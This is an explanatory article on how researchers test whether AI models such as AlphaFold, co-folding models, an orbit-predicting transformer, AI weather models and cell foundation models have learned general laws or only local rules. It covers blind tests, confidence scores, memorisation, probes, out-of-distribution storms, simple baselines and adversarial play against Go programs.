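AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, starts by looking up the protein's relatives in other species and lining up their sequences. The alignment holds clues about which residues touch. Suppose residue 12 has a positive charge, residue 80 has a negative one, and the two attract each other in the folded protein. A mutation that makes residue 12 negative would push them apart, and the protein may work again only if residue 80 becomes positive. Across many species, the two positions tend to change together. This pattern, called coevolution, suggests that two residues are close in space even if they are far apart along the chain.

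One part of the network passes information back and forth between the alignment and a table with an entry for every pair of residues. Another part turns the table into coordinates. The network then takes its output as new input and repeats the process a few times. DeepMind trained it on structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that AlphaFold 2 has learned an implicit mapping from sequences and evolutionary information to shapes, and does not derive its answer from a compact theory of folding.

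AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and ligands, which are molecules (often potential drugs) that bind to a protein. It starts from randomly placed atoms and removes the randomness step by step, so different random starts give different candidate structures. Models that predict the structure of a protein and its partner together are called co-folding models. The ESMFold systems instead use a protein language model, a network trained on huge numbers of protein sequences. Researchers have begun to identify the language model's internal concepts.

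### The blind test

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has held a blind test every two years since 1994. According to CASP (2026), laboratories tell the organisers about structures they are about to solve, and the organisers release only the sequences. Teams submit their predictions before the structures become public. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the part they judge, then compare the predictions with the measurements. In 2024, more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 models for more than 150 targets.

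The traditional CASP score, GDT_TS, measures distances. A program lays the prediction over the measured structure as well as it can and finds the percentage of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions. The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

The global distance test (GDT) scores a predicted protein structure by averaging the percentages of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their positions in the experimental structure. If a protein has 200 residues, of which 100 are within 1 Å, 140 within 2 Å, 180 within 4 Å and 196 within 8 Å, the percentages are 50, 70, 90 and 98, and the score is their average, 77. A prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as accurate as a structure determined by experiment. AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 in 2020.

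Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, recalls that John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said at the time that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem. Later rounds support him on the overall shape of single proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that in 2024 the predictors did not miss the fold of any target. Complexes of several proteins were harder. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of those targets were very difficult, especially antibodies bound to their antigens, and that each group got only about a quarter of the difficult ones right. The organisers saw signs that progress was levelling off and designed the 2026 round, CASP17, around the remaining failures.

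In a blind test, a network cannot copy the answer, but it may have trained on a close relative of the target. CASP results therefore best indicate a network's accuracy on new proteins whose relatives are about as well studied as the targets' relatives. This is why CASP17's organizers asked laboratories for proteins with few known relatives, such as viral ones.

### The leading systems in 2026

The results of CASP17 came out at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for the Xinhua news agency that EnsembleFold, from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin, took first place for single proteins, for complexes overall and for immune complexes. EnsembleFold runs several prediction engines side by side, then assesses the candidates and chooses among them. The report relies on information from the winning team's own centre and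 gives ranks without scores, so it doesn't show whether the plateau has ended.

The strongest AI system for drug discovery may be one that outsiders cannot examine. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a spin-off of Google DeepMind, announced IsoDDE. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap*, the company says IsoDDE is twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on proteins and ligands that differ greatly from the training data. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who works on open versions of AlphaFold, called it a major advance but added that "we know nothing of the details".

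Open models have improved quickly too. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (OpenDDE Project, July 2026) compared several of them on 164 recently released structures of antibodies bound to their targets. OpenDDE's training data includes no structures from after September 2021. The comparison used DockQ, which scores how well a predicted interface matches the real one from 0 to 1, and counted any score above 0.23 as a success.

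| Open model | Successful predictions |
|---|---|
| OpenDDE | 66.4% |
| ESMFold2 | 51.0% |
| Protenix-v1 | 50.0% |
| Boltz-1 | 25.0% |
| OpenFold3 | 21.9% |
| Chai-1 | 16.7% |

The project compiled this benchmark itself, and 0.23 is a lenient threshold, but the gaps between old and new models are large. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), the Chinese company ByteDance reports that its model Protenix-v1 beats AlphaFold 3 with the same cutoff for training data, a similar size and the same computing budget.

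Biohub, a research institute in California, used its model ESMFold2 to predict 1.1 billion protein structures, many of them from barely studied microbes in soil and seawater. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University told Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, that his biggest question was how well the model handles proteins very unlike the known ones. The first ESMFold did not handle such proteins especially well. Few measurements of these proteins exist to compare with the predictions, so users depend heavily on the model's own estimate of its accuracy.

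### The model's own confidence

AlphaFold gives every residue a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT, the predicted local distance difference test. The test compares a prediction with the true structure. It takes the distances between a residue and its surroundings, out to 15 Å, and averages the shares of them that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If there are 20 such distances, and 12, 16, 18 and 20 of them pass, the shares are 60%, 80%, 90% and 100%, and the residue scores 82.5. The true structure is available during training, so the network can learn to estimate this score from its own activations. For a new protein, the user gets only the estimate, because the true structure is unknown.

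Users usually read a pLDDT above 90 as very high confidence, 70 to 90 as confident, 50 to 70 as low and below 50 as very low. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested these scores by superimposing AlphaFold 2's predictions on structures from the Protein Data Bank and recording how far each predicted residue was from its measured position.

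| pLDDT | Median error | Residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The scores are informative, because the error grows steadily as confidence falls. But even in the top band, one residue in ten was off by more than 2 Å, so a high score alone does not establish the exact position of a particular atom. A low score can indicate that a stretch of protein has no fixed shape, since AlphaFold often gives such stretches low confidence. In human proteins, 36% of residues have a score above 90, compared with 73% in the bacterium *E. coli*.

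#### Confidence between residues

Because pLDDT covers only a residue's surroundings, it hardly reflects whether distant parts of a protein are correctly placed relative to one another. AlphaFold estimates errors in relative placement separately, as the predicted aligned error, which has a value in ångströms for every pair of residues. The predicted aligned error for residues x and y is the network's estimate of how far y would be from its true position if the predicted and true structures were aligned so that the position and orientation of x matched exactly.

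Suppose a protein of 300 residues has two domains, compact units that each fold on their own, joined by a short flexible link. Every residue in both domains has a pLDDT above 90. The predicted aligned error is about 2 Å between residues in the same domain and about 25 Å between residues in different domains. If we align the predicted structure with the true one at residue 50, in the first domain, the rest of that domain should be about 2 Å out of place. Residue 250, in the second domain, should be about 25 Å out of place, which is a large error given that a domain of this size is only about 35 Å across.

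The prediction therefore supports the shape of each domain but not their arrangement. A biologist could use it to look for a binding pocket inside either domain, but not to argue that the two domains touch and form a pocket between them, even though the picture shows them in one position. The real protein may not have a single arrangement, since domains joined by a flexible link can move.

CASP's distance score for the same protein would be quite different from its pLDDT. If the two domains are the same size and each has a perfect shape, but their arrangement is badly wrong, the best overlay of the predicted and real structures fits only one domain, so the score is about 50 out of 100. Assessors often divide proteins into domains and score each separately, so high domain scores don't show whether the domains are arranged correctly.

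#### When the confidence is wrong

CASP's organisers have found predictors' estimates of their own models' accuracy consistently reliable, with some exceptions for complexes. *Benchmarking of AlphaFold2 accuracy self-estimates as indicators of empirical model quality* (Edmunds, Genc and McGuffin, 2024) examines a problem from the 2022 round, in which AlphaFold 2 gave varying confidence to about equally good models of complexes.

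Choosing among candidate structures is still a weak point. OpenDDE succeeds on 66.4% of complexes when the model picks its own best candidate, and on 80.1% when someone who knows the true structure picks. So for about one complex in seven, the model produced an acceptable structure but ranked a bad one higher. Running the model from hundreds of random starts raises the 80.1% to nearly 90%, but a user who doesn't know the true structure can't get most of that gain.

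### Comparing predictions with measurements

The remaining check is to measure the protein's structure. In X-ray crystallography, researchers shine X-rays through a crystal of the protein and use the scattered rays to calculate a map of where its electrons are. They then fit a model of the atoms to the map and deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank. Where the map is blurred, the model depends partly on the researchers' judgement, so a disagreement with AlphaFold's prediction might result from a mistake in the model.

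Terwilliger and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing AlphaFold 2's predictions directly with 102 good-quality maps, which they had calculated without any information from the deposited models. They had used AlphaFold predictions as a starting point for the maps, so any bias this introduced would probably favour AlphaFold.

The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the deposited models. Part of the gap came from gentle distortion over long distances. When Terwilliger and colleagues bent the predictions to follow the deposited models more closely, the correlation rose only to 0.67.

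Proteins are flexible, and two crystals of the same protein can give slightly different structures. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of measured structures in which the same molecules had packed together differently. The members of a pair differed by a median of 0.6 Å, while predictions differed from measured structures by 1.0 Å. The contrast was larger in the side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the main chain and carry out much of a protein's chemistry. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of predicted side chains had a different conformation from the deposited one, and 7% clearly contradicted the map. The figures for the pairs of crystals were 6% and 2%.

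Errors were just as common among the residues that researchers had singled out. The publications about these structures named 733 residues, mostly because they did something important, and 53 of the predicted side chains (again 7%) contradicted the map. A chemist designing a drug to target one of those residues therefore has a reason to measure its position experimentally first.

Even so, the predictions have passed a demanding practical test in X-ray crystallography, where they can speed up the measurements used to check them. A crystallographer's detector records the strength of the scattered X-rays but not their phase, which is needed to calculate the electron density map. One remedy is to start from a model that already closely resembles the protein. *AlphaFold two years on*, a 2024 review, describes cases in which AlphaFold's predictions worked as starting models after every model from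 the Protein Data Bank had failed.

A predicted structure that disagrees with one crystal structure is not always less useful. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, from October 2026, notes that AlphaFold 2's structures had done worse than measured ones at reproducing the known positions of ligands. But when researchers used both kinds of structure to search for new ligands, they found about as many with the predicted structures as with the measured ones, and of about the same quality. The predicted structures may have captured other shapes that the proteins can take.

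### Proteins that switch between two folds

Most of the tests so far compare a prediction with one measured structure, which doesn't show whether the network has learned why a protein takes that structure. Fold-switching proteins can be used to test this, because they rearrange part of their chain into a different fold, often when they bind to another molecule. A network that had learned the energies of different shapes should find both folds, whereas a network that matches sequences to familiar structures might find only one.

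Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested 92 fold-switching proteins whose two structures were already public when DeepMind trained the version of AlphaFold 2 they used. They ran AlphaFold 2 in several modes, AlphaFold 3, and two techniques that vary the alignment to produce other shapes. They counted a method as successful for a protein if it produced both folds. AlphaFold 3 succeeded for 7 proteins, and the best single method succeeded for 18. All the methods together, with more than 280,000 predicted structures, succeeded for 32, or 35%.

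A lack of coevolutionary evidence explains only some of the failures. An earlier analysis had found such evidence for both folds in the alignments of 56 of the proteins, but the AlphaFold 2 methods still missed one of the folds in 35 of them.

Keeping only the most confident predictions, which is normally sensible, would have discarded correct structures and left a higher proportion of wrong ones. Of all the structures that the best single method produced, 30% matched neither real fold, compared with nearly 70% of its highest-ranked structures.

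Chakravarty and colleagues then tried seven fold switchers whose second structures had become known only after training. With about 280,000 further predictions, AlphaFold found the alternative fold of just one. They concluded that some of the earlier successes came from memorised structures. One in seven sounds much worse than 35%, but seven is a small number. If the true success rate were still 35%, the chance of at most one success would be

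0.65⁷ + 7 × 0.35 × 0.65⁶ ≈ 0.23,

so this comparison alone is weak evidence of memorisation.

A better test changes the network's training data. Schafer and Porter (2024), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, used CFold, a copy of the AlphaFold 2 network trained on a smaller set of structures. They tested it on eight fold switchers whose alternative folds AlphaFold 2 had predicted, apparently because it had memorized them. Of the alternative folds missing from its training set, CFold predicted only one accurately and with high confidence. Because the two networks have the same design, this suggests that most of AlphaFold 2's success on these proteins came from its training data.

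The January 2026 review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* finds that AlphaFold 3 and similar newer models still tend to predict a protein's dominant shape and often predict its alternative shapes poorly. CASP17 included a category for proteins with several shapes.

### Altered binding sites

Researchers can test co-folding models more directly, because a chemist can often predict what should happen when a binding site changes. On one common benchmark, AlphaFold 3 places the ligand within 2 Å of its true position in 80.5% of cases, or 93.2% if the user specifies the pocket, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. The model might do this by computing how the ligand and the pocket attract each other, or it might have learned that this kind of protein usually has this kind of ligand in this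 place.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, separated the two explanations by spoiling the pocket. Their main example was an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. They changed the enzyme's sequence in three ways:

- They replaced the residues around the ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold the ATP in place.
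- They replaced them with phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid, which fills the pocket so that the ATP no longer fits.
- They replaced each one with an amino acid of very different shape and chemistry.

Masters and colleagues then used AlphaFold 3 and three other co-folding models to predict the structure of the altered enzyme with ATP. The models still tended to put the ATP in or near the old pocket, sometimes with overlapping atoms. They concluded that the models depart from basic physics and may have overfitted to their training data.

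One weakness of this test is that a co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere, even if the ATP would really float off. For the glycine version, the old pocket may be as good a guess as any other place. The phenylalanine version is stronger evidence, because a prediction in which atoms overlap is wrong wherever the ATP would actually go. The altered enzymes are also very unlike natural proteins, in which evolution rarely changes a whole pocket at once. The test therefore shows that the models' placement of a ligand can be almost independent of the contacts that would hold it there, but not how often this leads to errors on natural proteins.

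In May 2026, *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reported similar evidence for natural proteins. It found that the accuracy of current methods closely tracks how similar a case is to their training data, whichever measure of success is used. In some failures the model never produced the correct position, and in others it ranked an incorrect one higher. IsoDDE's reported gains are on the dissimilar cases where other models fail, but nobody outside the company can disrupt a binding pocket and see what the model then predicts.

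### Has AlphaFold learned an energy function?

An energy function assigns a number to every possible shape of a protein, with lower numbers for more stable shapes. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, argued that AlphaFold 2 has learned an approximate one. There are far too many shapes to try them all, so on their account the network uses the coevolutionary clues to find roughly the right region, then uses the learned energy function to judge which shapes in that region are good.

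To test this, Roney and Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold a single sequence with no alignment, together with a candidate structure. They scored each candidate using the network's confidence and how much the network changed the structure. These scores ranked candidates by their true quality as well as or better than the best existing methods. A network that relied only on coevolution would have had no information for ranking them. Memorized structures could also have helped, since a network could favor candidates close to a structure from its training data. But they also ranked candidates for targets from the 2020 CASP round, whose structures were not in the training data.

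This is hard to square with the idea that AlphaFold only looks things up, and the fold switchers are hard to square with the idea that it has learned the physics. The two results are compatible if the learned function is crude. At equilibrium, the ratio between the numbers of molecules in two shapes A and B is

N_A / N_B = exp((G_B − G_A) / RT),

where G is the free energy of each shape, R is a constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature RT is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole. If B lies 10 kilocalories above A, there are about 20 million molecules in shape A for every one in B. If B lies only 1.4 above A, the ratio is about ten to one, so B is rare but real. A function with an error of 3 kilocalories would easily reject the first B as a bad candidate, but could not reliably say which shape wins in the second case. Fold switchers are mostly of the second kind. Chakravarty and colleagues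 found that AlphaFold 2 favoured the lower-energy fold half the time, as often as a coin would.

The learned function also need not be a physical energy. Structures in the Protein Data Bank are mostly stable, so a function that scores how much a shape resembles them will often agree with the energy. The two differ when someone changes the physics but keeps the resemblance, as Masters and colleagues did with the ATP pocket. Their models were mostly newer than the one Roney and Ovchinnikov studied and had a different task, so the pocket test doesn't refute the ranking result. Together, the tests suggest that AlphaFold can judge whether a fold suits a sequence, but that users can't rely on it to calculate the effects of an arbitrary change.

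### Why the final fold does not explain folding

People often use "the protein folding problem" to refer to at least two problems: predicting the shape a protein chain ends up in, and explaining how it gets there.

The second problem is difficult because a chain cannot find its shape by trying every possible one. If each of 100 residues could take just three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. At ten trillion shapes a second, trying them all would take around 10²⁷ years. Yet many small proteins fold in less than a second. An explanation has to cover which parts form first, what intermediate shapes the chain passes through and what slows it down.

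A correct final structure doesn't tell us how fast a protein folds. The final structure depends on which shape has the lowest energy, while the speed depends mainly on the height of the energy barriers along the way. A mutation that raised the barrier by 4.2 kilocalories per mole would make folding about a thousand times slower at room temperature. If it changed nothing else, the final structure would stay the same, and so would a perfect prediction of it.

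The steps AlphaFold takes to predict a structure do not show how the protein folds. The network refines a structure repeatedly, and the stages can look like folding when played as a film. But much of the network's information comes from related proteins in other species, whereas a protein chain in a cell folds because of the forces on its own atoms. Chakravarty and colleagues describe an example in RfaH, a bacterial protein. Part of RfaH switches between two folds, and AlphaFold 2 confidently predicted a hybrid of them. Some researchers had proposed that such unexpected predictions might be intermediate stages of folding. Experiments have found a real intermediate for RfaH, but it tends to form a helix in the region where AlphaFold predicted a hairpin of flat strands.

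## Testing whether accurate predictions rest on a general law

Researchers have used planetary orbits to test whether a network that predicts accurately has learned the law behind its data. We have known the law of planetary motion since 1687, so they can compare it with what the network has learned. The same comparison isn't possible for AlphaFold, because nobody can write down the full law of protein folding.

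### Why a good score is not enough

Researchers usually test a network on held-out data, examples they set aside at random before training. Random selection makes these examples resemble the training examples, so the network will score well with any rule that works on examples of that kind.

Suppose all our data on falling objects come from altitudes below 10 kilometres. One rule is that everything accelerates at 9.81 metres per second squared. Newton's rule is that the acceleration shrinks with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre. At 10 kilometres the two rules differ by about 0.3%, so they would score nearly the same on these data. At the distance of the Moon, about 60 times the Earth's radius, the constant rule gives an acceleration about 3,600 times too large.

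A network can also combine many local rules, each of which works in one region of the data. More examples from the same regions improve the network's score without making any rule more general. Several tests can reveal whether a network relies on local rules, but some require far more resources than others.

| Test | What a failure suggests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Split the data by kind, for example by ocean, instead of at random | The rules hold only for the kinds in the training data | Someone has to know which differences matter, and usually has to train the network again |
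| Remove extreme cases from training | The network can't extend a pattern to stronger cases | Repeated training from scratch |
| Search for inputs that break the model | Its success depends on the inputs people normally supply | A lot of computation, and an unsuccessful search proves little |
| Compare with a simple baseline | The score is no evidence of deeper knowledge | Very little |
| Request another quantity that the same law determines | The network can't reuse whatever it has learned | Someone must already know the law, and adapting the network may change it |

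### A network trained on planetary orbits

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also explains much else, such as the tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn this law.

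They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets, and ignored the planets' slight pull on one another. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 observations of the bodies' positions, taken a week or six months apart. To turn positions into tokens, the separate items that a language model takes as input, they divided each axis into 7,000 bins covering −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 billion tokens to predict the next token in a sequence.

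When it predicted planets' positions in new solar systems one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that leaves each planet where it was. A hundred steps ahead, the error was still about 1,000 times smaller.

#### The inductive bias probe

A few examples are always compatible with many general rules. The inductive bias of a learning system is its tendency to settle on some of these rules and not others. A physicist who sees a few examples about orbits will try rules that involve mass, position and velocity. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned mechanics should do the same, and tested this as follows:

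1. They defined the state of each orbit in Newton's terms, as masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The state at one moment determines where the planet goes next.
2. They invented 100 small tasks. In each task the right answer was a different weighted sum of the numbers in the state, and they supplied 100 examples with answers.
3. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each task, meaning that they continued its training on those examples.
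4. They gave all 100 copies the same new orbits and compared the answers for pairs of orbits.
5. They repeated the procedure with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly.

For two orbits x and x′, the comparison in step 4 is essentially

D(x, x′) = average over the 100 copies of (m(x) − m(x′))²,

where m(x) is a copy's answer for x. If the network generalises from the state, D should be small for two orbits in nearly the same state and larger for orbits in different states, as it is for the oracle. Nobody has to decide whether any single answer is right, which is useful because several ways of extending 100 examples can be legitimate.

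Unlike the oracle, the network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in very similar ones.

A simpler example of the same probe uses a walker on a line of five positions. From position 1, the moves "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both lead to position 2. A network that keeps track of position should treat the two sequences alike in any new task that depends on position. A transformer trained on such sequences always proposed a legal next move. But it scored only 0.48 for treating sequences that end at the same position alike and 0.68 for distinguishing those that end at different positions, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

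Results from the board game Othello suggest that networks instead learn just enough to make their predictions. Networks trained on lists of moves tended to group together different board positions that allow the same next moves. This grouping is enough to predict a legal move, so training gave the networks little reason to represent the whole board.

#### The force laws

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the orbit network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. They gave it the true force for 1% of the observations in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

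A larger experiment used 10,000 simulated systems of one star and one planet. For each of the 1,000 test systems, the researchers gave the network the true size of the force at two moments. This should have been plenty, because the masses within a system never change and the force falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. The researchers then took five random samples of the network's predictions and ran a symbolic regression on each, which searches for a short formula that fits. In the formulas below, r is the distance and m₁ and m₂ are the masses.

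| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the data and the search were not at fault. The oracle only looked up the two most similar states among its examples.

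Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The table is weaker evidence for this than for the claim that the network doesn't follow Newton's law. All five samples came from one set of test predictions, and if those predictions follow no short formula, the search may return a different bad fit for each sample.

### Did the test erase the law?

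Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it may itself cause a failure seen afterwards. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the forces predicted by the probe had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 after the whole network was fine-tuned. A probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the first probe's accuracy came partly from the network's own computation.

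They traced the damage to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. As the network adapted to these examples, its activations became less informative about speed and distance. Symbolic regression on the probe's output found a 1/r² term, but also a term in distance and mass that doesn't belong in Newton's law.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. The original network predicted a simulation of exploding stars badly, and a probe on it had a correlation of about 0.2 with the true energy. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably by teaching the network something new.

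So the orbit network probably held a rough version of the force that someone who already knew about forces could extract. The inductive bias probe instead measures whether the network uses such information when it learns a new task, and this network did not use it.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame much of the failure on the 7,000 bins. A transformer starts with unrelated codes for neighbouring bins and has to learn from data that they are neighbours. The network that Vafa and colleagues released had only partly learned this, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network can't work out accurate distances without accurate positions.

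Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, with some noise added to the past positions so that the networks learned to tolerate their own errors. They also varied the number of past positions that a network could see. In Newton's mechanics two are enough if the time step Δt is short, because

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t) Δt² / |r(t)|³,

where r is now the planet's position relative to the star, M the star's mass and G the gravitational constant. The last term is the effect of gravity.

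When a network was given only two positions, a probe recovered the force almost perfectly, accounting for 99.9% of the variation. With 100 positions, that figure fell to about 90%, but a probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. The first network had become Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted orbits better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so choosing by prediction score would have selected the network with the less precise force.

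### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting is a test case where errors have practical consequences. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained the AI model FourCastNet on global weather from 1979 to 2015 and tested it on the strongest tropical cyclones of 2018 to 2023. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event so rare that the record contains no example.

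They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. For one version of the model, they removed every training sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data and roughly eliminated cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. To check whether having less data could explain the result, they trained another version after removing the same amount at random while keeping all the strong storms.

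The test set had 20 Category 5 storms, with pressures below 970 hectopascals. The versions trained on strong storms forecast them fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in its output indicated that the forecast was unreliable.

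All these versions scored similarly on global weather and weaker cyclones, so the usual measures would not have revealed the problem. But the experiment required training 25 separate models, each for about a week on four powerful processors.

Sun and colleagues trained some of the 25 models without strong tropical storms from one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These models still forecast that storms in that ocean would intensify, often to Category 5 pressures, so they could apply what they had learned in one ocean to another. Strong storms outside the tropics were in the training data throughout, but they did not help with tropical ones. Storms outside the tropics can have pressures just as low, but different processes drive them.

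Even the successful versions did not respect a basic law of cyclones. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the inward push from pressure differences roughly balances the effects of the wind's circular motion and of the Earth's rotation:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the speed of the circling wind, g the acceleration of gravity and f a number that depends on latitude. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts broke this balance whether or not the training data had included strong storms. A model can evidently forecast a storm's intensity fairly well without it.

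FourCastNet is an early model, and newer ones do much better on extremes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that AI models that give probabilities beat the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts of record heat in every region. They attribute many of the earlier failures to unsuitable comparisons between single forecasts. This need not conflict with the cyclone experiment, because a temperature that sets a record in one place may be ordinary in another place in the training data.

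### Comparing with a rule that contains no biology

A cell foundation model is a large network trained on measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells. Biologists hope it can predict how switching a gene on or off changes a cell, which would save many experiments. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five such models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately crude rules.

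In one data set, researchers had boosted 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The crude rule for genes A and B was

prediction = (activity with A) + (activity with B) − (activity with neither),

on a logarithmic scale. So if boosting A doubles the activity of some third gene and boosting B triples it, the rule predicts that boosting both will multiply it by six. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this rule.

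The rule cannot predict interactions, in which two genes together have an effect that their separate effects don't suggest. Knowledge of biology should help most in these cases. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possibilities, but no model identified them better than assuming that the cell doesn't change at all. For genes that nobody had perturbed in the training data, none of the models they could test consistently beat the average of the training results. For most genes, three of the models gave the same prediction whichever genes the researchers had perturbed.

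Baselines take little effort to run, but a weak one can make a model look better than it is. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced one of the seven models, reported that the model outperformed the alternatives on unseen genes. Those alternatives included a no-change rule and CPA, a model not designed for unseen genes, but they did not include the simple average.

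The comparison by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four data sets, all from laboratory cell lines, but *Systema* tested ten data sets and found that simple averages did about as well as three established methods. Foundation models do better on the measures used in some newer benchmarks, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the question unsettled. A model that only ties with a crude rule may still have learned some biology, but its score isn't evidence that it has.

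### Searching for inputs that break the model

All these tests use cases that someone collected or simulated. An adversary can instead search for cases where the system fails. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that played at a superhuman level, and their program won more than 97% of the games. This suggests that KataGo's superhuman play did not rest on a general grasp of the game.

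One program beat KataGo by luring it into positions where it made serious blunders, rather than by playing Go well. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help. KataGo's victories over normal opponents had not revealed this weakness because those opponents had no reason to steer the game into such positions.

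The obvious defence is to train the program on the games it lost. Wang and colleagues reported that versions of KataGo trained this way still had the core weakness. Such training may teach a program to recognise particular traps without correcting the misjudgement behind them.

### Relying on a model within a known range

A model can be reliable within a known range without capturing the general law. Kepler's ellipses were useful for decades before anyone could explain them, and even Newton's law gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong. A modern example is the system described in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, which belongs to the WeatherNext family and has run live since June 2025. It gives over a day more warning of a storm's path than the best global models and predicts intensity better than specialised ones. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use it, and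 they can judge it by its record whether or not it respects the balance of winds.

It is hard to know where the range ends, and geography can be a poor guide. In April 2024, a storm in Dubai brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over the area. The most in the AI weather model GraphCast's training data for that area was 33. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, report that GraphCast still forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. Its training data contained similar storms elsewhere with as much rain or more. When the researchers capped the rain from those other storms at 30 millimetres and fine-tuned GraphCast on the altered data, its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30.

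The model also learned something false about heavy storms from the capped data, so this test is less clean than removing the storms and training from scratch. But it takes far less compute, and it supports the same conclusion as the experiment with oceans, that the range depends more on the kinds and strength of events the model has seen than on where they happened.

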